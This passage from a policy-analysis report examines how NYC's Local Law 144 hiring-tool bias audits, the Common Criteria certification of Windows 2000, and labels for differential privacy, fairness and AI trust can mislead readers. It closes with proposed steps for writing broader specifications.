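Small categories can have a large effect on the results. In the "culture fit" example, one of the two highest-scoring categories consists of four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, three of whom scored above the median. If the fourth had too, their rate would have been 100%, and the ratio for Hispanic men would have dropped from 1.00 to about 0.75 with no change in their own scores. The rule lets auditors leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, if they explain why and publish the category's numbers. In the rule's other example, with 2,571 applicants, the only ratio below 0.80 is 0.789, for 17 Native American or Alaska Native women. They make up 0.7% of the applicants,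 so an auditor could omit their ratio. Omitting it is statistically defensible, since selecting one more of these women would have raised the ratio to 0.90, but the smallest groups may then not be assessed at all.

Auditors and employers also have a lot of freedom in choosing the data. The audit must normally use historical data from real use of the tool, but employers can pool their data, even if they hire for different kinds of job. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose an employer's tool selects 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.40. If other employers contribute data on 5,000 men and 5,000 women, with half of each group selected, the pooled ratio is 0.99, and the first employer can post that figure. Employers can also limit the data to particular periods or regions. *From Transparency to Accountability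 and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) observes that employers have to disclose such choices, but that the rules leave it largely to auditors to decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

An auditor may use test data if there are too few historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, a term the department has not defined. The department requires only that the audit explain where the test data came from. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the applicants' scores came from a random-number generator. Random scores produce similar rates for every group whatever the tool does, so these audits can't show whether the tool is biased. Only 16% of audit reports used test data.

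Finally, the audit covers a tool, not the whole hiring process. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that it is unclear what counts as "the tool" when an employer combines a résumé parser, a ranking algorithm and a cut-off from different suppliers. Suppose candidates pass through three tools in turn, and each tool selects 50% of one group and 42.5% of another, an impact ratio of 0.85. Then 12.5% of the first group and 7.7% of the second get through all three, so the impact ratio for the whole process is 0.61.

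### Scored tools and the median

Many tools give candidates a score and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these tools, the rule replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a category's members who score "above the sample's median". An auditor can calculate this without knowing any employer's cut-off, which is convenient when a tool has many customers. But the result only describes an employer that advances the top-scoring half of its applicants.

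Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, show what the median can miss. In one of their examples, two groups have normally distributed scores with the same average, 50, but different spreads. Take standard deviations of 2 and 18 and groups of equal size. The impact ratio then depends almost entirely on how many people the employer selects:

| Share of all applicants selected | Group with similar scores | Group with widely spread scores | Impact ratio |
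|---|---|---|---|
| Top 90% | 100% | 80% | 0.80 |
| Top 50% (the rule's measure) | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Top 25% | 7% | 43% | 0.15 |
| Top 10% | 0% | 20% | 0.00 |

An employer that interviews only the top tenth would see nobody from the first group, yet its published audit would report perfect equality.

Real scores are less extreme. Filippi and colleagues analysed ten models that a recruitment company had trained, with data on 77,460 candidates. The company advanced people who scored above 50 out of 100. The researchers compared the ratio at that cut-off with the ratio at the median for gender and ethnicity separately, making 20 comparisons. In four of them, all for ethnicity, one ratio fell below 0.80 and the other did not.

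| Model | Group | Ratio at the median | Ratio at the company's cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | 0.800 | 0.786 |
| 2 | Asian | 0.799 | 0.912 |
| 3 | Two or more races | 0.852 | 0.746 |
| 5 | Two or more races | 0.879 | 0.775 |

The median failed to show a low ratio in three of the 20 cases, though one of these, model 1, is borderline, and it gave a doubtful warning in one other. The two measures agreed in the remaining 16. This error rate is modest, but the company's cut-off was in the middle of the scale, where the median should work best. The measures could differ more for a company that hired only from the top of the scale.

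Filippi and colleagues suggest averaging the ratio over all possible cut-offs, or reporting the share of cut-offs at which it is at least 0.80. If the employer's cut-off is known, they suggest that the auditor use it. The researchers work for Holistic AI, a company that conducts these audits. The company warned the city about the problem in January 2023, in a comment listed on the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023). The department adopted the median anyway three months later.

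### What employers have published

In the law's first months, 155 students working with Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for jobs. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

The 95% of employers for which the students found no audit report did not necessarily break the law. Some may use no such tool, some may have decided that their tool falls outside the definition, and some may have posted a report that the students did not find. Outsiders cannot tell these cases from violations, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". An employer might also carry out an audit and withhold a bad result, because the maximum fine is about $547,500 a year and a discrimination lawsuit based on the published figures could cost much more. Published ratios may therefore look better than those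 of hiring tools in general.

Gerchick and colleagues later found 116 audits, in 44 reports, from the period up to early November 2024. At least one impact ratio was below 0.80 in 53% of the audits. This is compatible with the earlier study, in which 96% of the individual ratios were above 0.80. If an audit contains 20 ratios and each has an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.80, there is a 56% chance that at least one will. The share of audits with a low ratio is therefore a poor measure of bias, and so is the share of ratios that look acceptable.

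Missing data are a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the calculations left those people out. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues assumed in turn that all x unknown applicants belonged to one group. If the group has n known applicants, of whom s were selected, its true selection rate must lie between

s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x).

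The rule's example with 2,571 applicants leaves out another 250 whose race or sex is unknown. Its impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84, based on 170 selected out of 390. If all 250 unknown applicants were Black and the comparison group's rate stayed the same, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27, depending on how many of them were selected. Under the same deliberately extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.80. Dividing the unknown applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones lowers that figure to 28%.

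Some companies nevertheless made sweeping claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit apparently omitted the number of applicants in each group. When the law took effect, news reports also said that companies would have to prove their software was free of racial and gender bias. An impact ratio cannot prove this, and the law sets no minimum ratio.

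### Weak enforcement and a narrow definition

A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller called the department's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Among other failings, the department handled complaints poorly and reviewed companies' compliance inaccurately. *NYC Local Law 144* (Langley, 2026) reports that the department reviewed 32 companies and found one potential violation, whereas the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17. These violations are unproven, but the difference is too large to be explained by a few borderline judgements. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by DCI Consulting, a firm that conducts bias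 audits itself.

Better enforcement would address employers that fail to post a required audit and audits that omit required information, such as the date of a tool's first use, which Gerchick and colleagues could not find in 86% of the audits. But even if the department had caught all 17 potential violations and every company had then complied fully, the new audits could still have used pooled data, ignored the employer's cut-off and excluded most applicants because their race was unknown. Only a change to the rule or the law would fix those problems.

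The definition's scope causes both kinds of failure. Employers can decide how much weight to give a tool's output. This makes the law hard to enforce, because an inspector who finds no audit would have to investigate how the employer makes decisions. The department has relied largely on complaints, but an applicant is unlikely to know whether a score counted for more than an interview.

### The case for a simple public number

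Because the impact ratio is simple, auditors can calculate it for any tool that selects or scores people, and readers can compare the results across tools and years. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) built software to automate the required tests, but in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* they identify problems with the law's data requirements and metrics.

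Because employers must publish the numbers behind each ratio, outsiders can check the arithmetic. Gerchick and colleagues found selection rates that did not match the applicant counts in the same table. They also found ratios above 1 in 54% of the audits, which should be impossible if the auditor compares every group with the most-selected one. They could estimate the effect of missing data only because the rule requires employers to report how many applicants have unknown demographic data. A broad written opinion that a tool was "fair" would have given them much less to examine.

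Having no passing score also has some merit. Wright and colleagues note that employers already have a strong incentive to aim for 0.80, and making it an official threshold would probably encourage them to adjust the data or the tool until it passed. A ratio of 0.72 is at least informative, but only if the employer publishes it and readers understand it.

The required calculations are explicitly a minimum, so auditors can do more. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) proposes a "criterion audit", in which an independent auditor checks a system against a public list of criteria derived from a law or standard. Each criterion must be specific enough for the auditor to decide unambiguously, from the available evidence, whether the system meets it. The auditor must have recognised training and publish at least part of the results, including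 an overall outcome such as pass or fail.

Lam and colleagues used this approach for audits under Local Law 144. The company tests its own system and submits the documents, and the auditor examines the quality of the testing and the company's policies and procedures. The audit therefore covers much that an impact ratio does not, such as who is responsible for responding to a bad result. The researchers acknowledge that rubber-stamping may be less likely when auditors test the system themselves, but argue that auditors judge more impartially when they are not assessing their own tests.

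An audit with more criteria is not necessarily stricter. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that said tools had "passed" various standards even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool in any respect. Employers may not publish failures, but then a published pass gives little indication of how hard it is to pass.

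The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools, including those used for employment decisions, affect employees, but it does not change what an audit must calculate. In August 2026, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* (2023) page still linked to a single rule for the audit law. Illinois, by contrast, amended its Human Rights Act to require employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and to prohibit them from using it in a discriminatory way. The amendments took effect in January 2026 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

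## Case reports from older security and privacy certification

Governments certified the security of ordinary software long before New York required audits of hiring tools, and some of those certificates are old enough to compare with later events. In October 2002, a US government scheme certified Microsoft's Windows 2000 operating system on the assumption that it would run on a network with no hostile outsiders. The following August, a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) attacked Windows 2000 and several related systems over the Internet.

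### How the Common Criteria divide a certificate

The scheme used the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. A protection profile, which is part of the certified property, lists the security functions that a type of product needs and describes the conditions in which people will use it. An evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, sets how thoroughly evaluators check the product, which determines the evidence for that property.

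The developer also submits a security target, which identifies the product and lists the functions the developer claims for it. Microsoft's *Windows 2000 Security Target* (2002) covers three editions of Windows 2000, with Service Pack 3 and one further fix, on eight models of Compaq and Dell computers. Microsoft claimed conformance to the Controlled Access Protection Profile at EAL4, plus an extra requirement about its procedures for fixing flaws. The same contractor, SAIC, prepared the security target for Microsoft and then evaluated the product against it in its testing laboratory. This doesn't prove that anyone was lenient, and validators from another organisation, the Aerospace Corporation, reviewed the laboratory's work.

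A high assurance level is of little use to a buyer who does not know which requirements the product was evaluated against. Jonathan Shapiro, an operating-systems researcher at Johns Hopkins University, gave an example in a critique that RISKS Digest (2002) reprinted. A customer might need a program that always paints the screen black, but a developer could earn EAL4 for one that very reliably paints it red.

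### The environment that the profile assumed

The *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), written by the US National Security Agency (NSA), is meant for "an assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needs protection against accidental or casual attempts to breach security. It is not meant to defend against determined, well-funded attackers.

The NSA assumed that users would cooperate, that administrators would be neither careless nor hostile, and that the computers would be in buildings with controlled access. It also assumed that every system the product communicated with would be under the same management and follow the same security rules. A computer on the Internet violates this last assumption when it exchanges data with a machine that someone else runs. Yet the same introductory passage that excludes determined attackers also describes conforming products as suitable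 for commercial and government environments.

The requirements came from criteria that the US Department of Defense had published in 1985. NSA started from three policies instead of listing explicit threats. Under these policies, only authorised people may use the system, they may access only the information they need, and the system must hold them accountable for what they do. The main mechanism is discretionary access control, in which users decide who else may open their files.

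A system can enforce an access-control policy perfectly and still fail to protect its users. If an employee opens an e-mail attachment that contains a virus, the virus runs with the employee's permissions. When it tries to delete the employee's files, the operating system checks those permissions and allows the deletion, as the policy requires.

The official documents differ about whom the system should withstand. The National Information Assurance Partnership's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), the government scheme's account of the result, also describes "a relatively benign environment", but says that users are not expected to be trustworthy and may try to bypass the security controls. NSA had assumed that users would cooperate. A buyer who read both documents could reasonably wonder whether the certificate covered a dishonest employee. Both documents require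 the whole network to be under one management.

### What EAL4 measured

Common Criteria (1999) sets out what evaluators examine at each level. The first four levels differ mainly in how they cover design documents, code and vulnerabilities.

| Level | Design documents | Code | Search for vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Description of functions and interfaces | None | None required |
| EAL2 | High-level design added | None | Developer looks for obvious ones |
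| EAL3 | High-level design in more detail | None | Developer looks for obvious ones |
| EAL4 | Low-level design added | A subset | Independent analysis as well as the developer's |

At EAL4, the independent analysis must show that the product resists attackers with "a low attack potential". Evaluators also check the developer's tests and run some of their own. For Windows 2000, the SAIC team installed five configurations and ran Microsoft's full set of automated tests on each. It then wrote further tests, partly for areas it thought Microsoft had missed or covered inadequately.

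The standard describes EAL4 as the highest level that developers could probably afford to apply to an existing product line. The level was therefore based partly on ordinary commercial practice, and not only on what customers might need. This is reasonable, because a level that no widely used product can reach doesn't help anyone choose between products.

Microsoft went beyond the EAL3 that NSA's profile required. The extra checking gave customers more reason to believe that Windows 2000 met its stated requirements, but those requirements still did not cover a network with hostile outsiders.

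### How Microsoft, critics and defenders read the result

In its announcement, Microsoft (2002) said that the certification covered "the broadest set of real-world scenarios yet achieved by any operating system", including virtual private networks and single sign-on. The announcement quoted an analyst at the research firm Gartner as saying that certification at such levels should be a top criterion for all software purchases. In an interview published the same day (Microsoft, 2002), Microsoft vice president Mike Nash said that certified products could still have vulnerabilities, but that certification gave "a higher level of assurance that the product is secure". Neither text mentions the assumptions about cooperative users and a single management.

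Shapiro said those assumptions meant that users should not connect the computer to the Internet, should not run e-mail, and should not install software unless they completely trusted its developer. He concluded that Microsoft had spent millions of dollars to show that Windows 2000 met "an inadequate set of requirements". He accepted that the profile was the most complete one then standardised for operating systems, and that commercial Unix-based systems were no better in this respect.

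Shapiro also objected to NSA's description of the profile as suitable for a "moderate level of risk". In the mailing-list post *Windows 2000 declared secure*, Shapiro (2002) called "moderate" a "very unfortunate" word and attributed it to a kind of grade inflation. He argued that people in the Common Criteria community modestly exaggerated how effective the assurance levels were because they worried that developers would see assurance as impossibly difficult.

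Shapiro overstated his criticism of EAL4 itself. He wrote that evaluators inspect essentially none of the code and are not required to examine the software at all. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, pointed out that the standard requires them to examine a subset. The evaluator chooses how much to sample and should sample more if the first sample raises concerns. Microsoft overstated the evaluation's thoroughness when it credited SAIC with "rigorous and exhaustive testing at the source-code level", because EAL4 requires nothing exhaustive.

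Rick Smith, who had taken part in evaluations, similarly defended the testing in a reply in RISKS Digest (2002). Shapiro had compared buying EAL4 software to buying a house without an inspection. Smith answered that home inspectors rarely try to burn flameproof drapes, but an EAL4 evaluation would require this if the security target claimed the drapes were flameproof. He doubted that higher levels would solve the problem for large products such as Windows, because even at EAL7 someone has to decide what to prove, and only a tiny fraction of the huge range of behaviour people rely on can be modelled mathematically.

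But both defenders agreed with Shapiro about the profile. Smith did not consider EAL4 an especially strong statement, particularly with this profile, and Jarvis accepted that the profile's requirements were not enough to protect a system connected to the Internet. The dispute was mostly about how good the evidence was and who was to blame for misunderstandings.

Jarvis blamed buyers who compare products by assurance level alone and never read the security target. This defence is partly fair, because the assumptions were public and NSA put the main ones in the profile's overview. But the security target runs to nearly 100 pages before its appendices, and few buyers could be expected to read it all. The trade press gave them mixed guidance. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) compared the certificate to the Good Housekeeping Seal of Approval, a general mark of quality,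 but also explained that certification does not establish whether a product meets a particular customer's security needs.

### Who chose the property

Peter Neumann, the moderator of the RISKS forum, thought the most fundamental problem was that organisations seeking an evaluation set the profiles that evaluators judge them against. However, NSA wrote the profile used for Windows 2000, and its requirements were older than the product, so Microsoft did not design the profile around Windows.

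Microsoft did choose which profile to use. NSA had also written a more demanding one, the Labelled Security Protection Profile, which adds mandatory access control, meaning system-wide rules that individual users cannot override. Jarvis argued that Microsoft could not have hoped to satisfy that profile, and that Internet users needed precisely these controls. If so, the product influenced which property was certified, even though Microsoft did not write the definition. A developer who can choose among published profiles can choose one that the product already meets or nearly meets.

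Neumann also warned that the certificate could be used in a setting the profile was never intended for. The profile assumes cooperative users and no determined attackers, so it is a poor match for an election. US voting-system standards published in 2002 did not require inspection of commercial off-the-shelf software in voting machines. Neumann observed that a machine built on Windows 2000 could therefore claim Common Criteria compliance even if it was "riddled with security flaws".

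### The flaw behind the Blaster worm

On 16 July 2003, Microsoft (2003) issued a critical security bulletin about a flaw in the Windows service for remote procedure calls, which lets a program on one computer run code on another. An attacker without an account on a machine could take complete control of it by sending a malformed message. The service was on by default. The patch applied to Windows 2000 with Service Pack 3, among other versions, so the flaw was almost certainly present in the software that SAIC had evaluated.

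On 11 August, CERT/CC (2003), a computer-security response centre at Carnegie Mellon University, published an advisory about a worm called Blaster that exploited the flaw. The advisory reported widespread activity and listed Windows 2000 among the affected systems. Some infected machines could not stay connected to the network long enough to download the patch.

The certified property did not cover attacks from the Internet. Microsoft likewise wrote in its bulletin that the service, in its ordinary form, was "not intended to be used in hostile environments such as the Internet". The certificate was therefore narrow in its assumed environment. A buyer who took "certified secure" to include protection on the Internet had relied on something the profile explicitly excluded.

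But the environment may not explain the whole failure. Microsoft noted that firewalls would normally block the attack from the Internet, but that the vulnerable ports would normally be reachable inside an organisation's network. A dishonest employee could have exploited the flaw from there. This attack is also outside the property if users cooperate, as NSA assumed, but it is arguably inside if users are untrustworthy, as the validation report described them. If so, the evaluators missed a serious flaw in the product, and the certificate had weak evidence as well as a narrow property.

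The flaw is partly excusable because EAL4 required resistance only to attackers with low attack potential, and discovering the flaw probably took considerable skill. Exploiting it took much less skill once someone had written a worm, so a vulnerability that most attackers can't exploit at the time of an evaluation can be one that anyone can exploit a year later.

The extra requirement in Microsoft's security target did address later flaws, since it covered the company's procedures for tracking vulnerabilities and distributing fixes. Microsoft released this patch almost four weeks before CERT/CC's advisory. But the certificate named Service Pack 3 and a single earlier fix, so customers who installed the new patch were no longer running exactly the evaluated software, and those who didn't remained vulnerable. sec-certs' archived record, *Microsoft Windows 2000 Professional, Server, and Advanced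 Server with SP3 and Q326886*, lists the certificate as valid from October 2002 to September 2012.

### What one case can establish

The Windows 2000 case shows that an official certificate, independent testing and published assumptions, even together, do not guarantee the protection that buyers expect. The profile, the security target and the validation report are all public, so readers can trace the gap between what was certified and what buyers expected to particular assumptions. This is harder to do with statistics on security failures, which may not record what each certificate covered.

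The case is not evidence of how often such failures happen. Windows 2000 attracted attention because it was widely used and Microsoft's security was already controversial, and people rarely write critiques of certified products that cause no trouble. Estimating a rate would require a list of all products certified against the same profile, including those that never failed, and a record of how each was used.

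The case also doesn't show that certification made anyone less safe. Windows XP and Windows Server 2003, which Microsoft had only begun to submit for evaluation in October 2002, had the same flaw. To tell whether the certificate did harm, researchers would need to know whether customers who relied on it took fewer precautions, such as installing a firewall, than they would have without it.

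## Surveys of what people take a guarantee to mean

Shapiro and Jarvis disagreed about who was to blame when buyers misread the Windows 2000 certificate, but neither had surveyed any buyers. The complaint that a definition misses the reasonable meaning of its name needs evidence of what readers understand the name to mean. Researchers have collected some of this evidence for differential privacy, and less for fairness rules and AI certificates.

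### Six descriptions of differential privacy

Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *I need a better description*, collected 76 descriptions of differential privacy from companies, news media and academic papers, and condensed them into six short ones. They then surveyed 1,208 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each respondent imagined being asked to share either their salary with a pay-transparency group or their medical records with a research charity. A control group read nothing about privacy protection, and the rest read one of the six descriptions. All respondents then answered true-or-false questions about who could learn their data.

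The correct answers depend on where the noise is added. In the local model, which Apple uses, the organisation never holds exact data. In the central model, it collects exact data and adds noise only to what it publishes. The central model protects people against leaks through published charts, but not against hackers, court orders, the organisation's own analysts or partners who receive the data. Most of the 76 descriptions did not distinguish the two models, and neither did the six in the survey.

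The table shows how each description changed the odds that a respondent thought their data was safe from a given leak, compared with the control group. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Gist of the description | Hackers | Court order | Analysts | Charts | Other organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The "gold standard" of privacy | 1.94* | 1.10 | 1.71 | 1.64* | 1.68 |
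| Adds statistical noise | 1.96* | 1.21 | 2.40* | 2.15* | 2.22* |
| Allows analysis without compromising anyone's privacy | 1.60 | 1.05 | 2.06* | 1.76* | 1.69 |
| Apple and Uber use it | 1.86* | 1.04 | 1.99* | 1.38 | 1.19 |
| "Almost no risk" in joining | 2.58* | 1.86* | 2.46* | 2.40* | 2.27* |
| Technical definition | 1.56 | 1.02 | 2.30* | 1.70* | 1.90* |

If a quarter of the control group had thought their data safe from hackers, an odds ratio of 2.58 would raise that share to 46%. Answers to a sixth question, about the organisation itself, showed no significant effects. Cummings and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons, so individual figures are less certain than the general pattern. Of the 36 comparisons, 18 were significant, while chance alone would produce about two.

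The sentence about Apple and Uber contains no information about hackers, yet it made people more confident that hackers could not get their data. That confidence is justified in a local system but not in a central one. Counting "I don't know" as wrong, respondents judged fewer than half of the leaks correctly if the system was local and about half if it was central.

In a separate survey of 1,216 people, Cummings and colleagues asked which leaks respondents would want to know more about before sharing their data. About 60% chose sharing with other organisations and 52% chose hackers, but only 41% chose published charts, the one leak that both models prevent. A certificate for a central system would therefore cover a leak that most of these people did not choose.

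None of the six descriptions made people significantly more willing to share their data. An earlier study by Xiong and colleagues had found that people were more willing to share when promised differential privacy. That study used longer descriptions and excluded people who misunderstood them twice, so the two results may apply to different kinds of readers. The survey shows that ordinary wording can create false beliefs about a central system, but not that those beliefs lead people to share more data.

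### Stating who can see the data

In a follow-up project, *Models Matter*, Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2024) tried to correct these beliefs. They began with 24 interviews. Four participants saw a diagram of the central model with hackers on the unprotected side of a "privacy barrier". Two of the four said the barrier would keep hackers out.

The researchers dropped the diagrams and surveyed 698 people about eight other explanations, each in a local and a central version. Four of the explanations included a table, modelled on nutrition labels, that listed five kinds of people and showed whether each might see the reader's data. Readers who had the table gave about one more correct answer out of five than readers of the best text from earlier research. Explanations without the table, including one that described how the noise works, did not significantly improve on that text.

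Smart and colleagues acknowledge that the table was "teaching to the test", since its rows match the questions, but argue that this matters little if the questions cover what people need to know. That seems right for a certificate. The result suggests that many readers were mistaken because they had not been told the fact, and that they could understand it once told. But some could not, and readers still gave 1.17 fewer correct answers about the local model than about the central one, apparently because they did not expect such strong protection. The table also presented protection as all or nothing, which is reasonable only when ε is small.

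How well people felt they understood an explanation was almost unrelated to their scores (a rank correlation of 0.085). A description of the process combined with a metaphor about disguises made people feel better informed but did not significantly improve their answers. A certifier who asks readers whether a label is clear will therefore learn little about whether they understand it.

### Understanding a fairness rule and agreeing with it

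*Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (Saha, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people could apply fairness definitions presented as rules for a hiring manager or similar decision-maker. In the first study, 147 people read a version of demographic parity and answered nine questions, with an average score of 6.2. One question was whether the rule always lets the manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants. It does not, because the best applicants may not include men and women in the same proportions as the whole pool.

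A second study gave each of 349 people one of four rules: demographic parity, equalized odds, or one of two versions of equal opportunity, a weaker condition that equalizes only one kind of error. After the researchers removed questions that fitted poorly with the rest, the average score was 53%. This may be little better than guessing, because most of the original nine questions had only two possible answers. Scores were lowest for the rule that equal shares of qualified men and qualified women should fail to get an offer, 11 percentage points below those for demographic parity. Respondents with a bachelor's degree scored 14 points higher than those who had not finished high school.

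In the first study, 57 of the 146 people who answered the question said they had relied at least partly on their own idea of a fair decision, even though they had the rule in front of them, and these 57 also scored lower. Readers who see only the word "fair" on a certificate can rely only on their own idea of what it means.

People who understood a rule better tended to like it less. In the first study, those who disagreed with parity averaged 7.0 correct answers and those who agreed averaged 5.5. The second study found the same tendency, but it was very weak, with a correlation of magnitude 0.11, which accounts for roughly 1% of the variation. People who understood the rule better may have seen what it permits, or they may be more critical of rules in general. Either way, public approval of a fairness definition in a poll would be poor evidence that the definition matches what people mean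 by fairness, unless the pollster also checked that they understood it.

### Trust in AI certificates

Studies of AI certificates mostly measure whether a label makes people trust a system, and their results conflict. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 302 people chosen to match the Swiss census and found that labels significantly increased trust and willingness to use AI. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally made no difference, except that trust rose among participants who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants as a whole wanted formal verification most, although they understood the seals for it least.

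*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 520 people in Germany imagined inheriting €100,000 and decided how much to give an adviser to invest. Some had a human adviser. The others had a program called FinBot, which came with either no assurance, a certificate from the testing organisation TÜV, or a mathematical proof of its "correct functioning".

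| | No assurance | Certified | Formally verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 |
| Sense of understanding the adviser (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 |
| Average investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 |

Only the differences in the second row were statistically significant. Both kinds of assurance came with a disclaimer, which may have weakened their effect. The certificate, for instance, did not ensure that FinBot worked correctly.

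People reported understanding the verified adviser better, but the questionnaire did not test whether they knew what the proof covered. The paper's example of a provable property is that the program recommends risky portfolios only to customers who accept risk. A program that put everyone's money into the same overpriced low-risk fund would have this property, although "correct functioning" suggests much more than that.

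Trust scores cannot reveal such a gap, because someone may trust a label for the wrong reason or distrust it while understanding it. Two other studies come closer to measuring what people take a label to mean. Tausch and colleagues describe a 1999 study by Houston and Taylor, in which shoppers who saw the WebTrust seal expected better products, although the seal covered an online shop's business and security practices and not its products. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024) found that the choice between those two words made little difference to users' attitudes. Users were, however, more likely to think the AI cares about people's wellbeing when it was called "trustworthy", which no test of a car's software would establish.

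Misplaced expectations may also harm the certifier. OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI services, summarises research in which unreliable systems lost more trust if they were certified, because users had expected more of them. A vendor's summary is weak evidence, and in the FinBot experiment trust depended much more on whether the investment succeeded than on the type of assurance.

### What experts want on a privacy label

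Dibia and colleagues interviewed 12 differential-privacy experts from ten organisations in 2024 about what a standard label should contain. The answers fell into nine categories. For each category, the table shows how many of the experts who rated it thought it important for the general public, and how many thought it important for technical readers.

| Category | Example | General public | Technical readers |
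|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy parameters | ε | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| | δ | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Unit of privacy | A record or a person | 6 of 8 | 7 of 7 |
| Deployment model | Local or central | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Empirical privacy metrics | Success rate of trial attacks | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Utility information | Error in the published figures | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Mechanism | Type of noise | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
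| Algorithm hyperparameters | Limits on extreme values | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Privacy interpretation | An attacker's error rates | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Other | Software used, purpose of the release | Not rated | Not rated |

Eleven of the 12 interviewees welcomed a standard label, and all 12 wanted it to include the privacy parameters. Seven said that discussions of differential privacy often overlook the unit of privacy. All 12 also supported a layered design, with a simple summary above the technical details, though the interviewers had suggested it.

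The experts disagreed on how to interpret ε. The values they considered acceptable ranged from 0.001 to 20. Five experts considered values of 4 or less common or ideal. One said that anything above 10 is "basically no privacy", while another would accept 20 for data with many variables. The 2020 census used an ε above 50, which is higher than any value they considered acceptable. One expert thought ε was unimportant for both audiences, because in practice the values are often too large to guarantee much.

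The experts also disagreed about whether to give people information on accuracy. Some thought people would want to know whether their data would be useful, but one feared that organisations would use this information to talk people into accepting less privacy. Two experts favoured reporting the results of trial attacks, which are easier to explain than ε, but one of the two warned that average results can hide the worst cases.

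These views come from a small group the researchers recruited partly through their professional network, and the counts in the lower rows are based on very few people. On the general public, the experts agreed mainly that nobody yet knows how best to explain the guarantee to them.

### When readers are confused or divided

Survey answers cannot simply serve as the specification. In the survey by Cummings and colleagues, respondents were more confident that their data was safe from hackers after reading that Apple and Uber use differential privacy, but no more confident that it was safe from court orders. Both leaks depend on whether the organisation holds exact data, so no ordinary system could match these beliefs. Respondents also had different concerns, since no single leak worried much more than 60% of them. Finally, most of these surveys deliberately tested people who knew little about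 the subject, but the reasonable meaning of a name is the guarantee an informed person would expect from it.

Surveys are better at showing which omissions mislead. The evidence is strongest for the deployment model. Descriptions that omit it encourage beliefs that are false for central systems, and a table explaining the model's consequences corrects many of those beliefs. Only three of the 12 experts rated the deployment model at all, so a survey of experts alone might have understated its importance. Omitting the type of noise is probably harmless for the public, who would be unlikely to draw any conclusion from knowing it.

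Experts consider the unit of privacy essential, but neither survey about differential privacy asked whether people assume that a guarantee covers everything about them. People probably do assume this, and a guarantee for one text sequence would probably surprise them, but that is a judgement, not a survey finding. The prediction by Cullen and colleagues that the word "guarantee" makes users of certified classifiers complacent is also a judgement, since none of these studies asked what people think "certified robust" means.

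## How to write and test a broader specification

Surveys can show which omissions mislead readers, but someone still has to write a specification that an assessor can check. The failures in earlier sections suggest a procedure:

1. State the requirement in words before examining the system.
2. Have someone other than the builder write the specification.
3. List the population, unit, parameters, attacker and period that it covers.
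4. Check that trivial and known-bad systems fail it.
5. Pair each property with one that rules out uselessness, such as accuracy.
6. Print on the certificate what it does not cover.

Researchers have tested some of these steps, mostly outside certification, and have only proposed others. Nobody appears to have tested all six together.

### Writing the specification

The requirement comes first because someone who has already seen the system may write a specification that only describes what it does, as language models did when they copied bugs into specifications. The evidence that the order itself helps is weaker. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the models that analysed the requirement first did slightly better, but they could also revise their work, which may explain the gain.

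A requirement in words can still be too vague to use. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues, 2025) discusses a loan system that must treat applicants fairly "regardless of their financial background". Nobody could test this, because it does not define fair treatment, and "financial background" might include income, employment or address. Ramadan and colleagues want a fairness requirement to state whom it protects, which characteristics the system should not normally use to distinguish between people, which notion of fairness applies, and which attributes the system may use even if this disadvantages a protected group. For instance, a driving-test authority may refuse blind applicants. Stating such exceptions lets other people object to them. Ramadan and colleagues plan software to help engineers fill in these details,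 but theirs is a position paper and they have not tested the idea.

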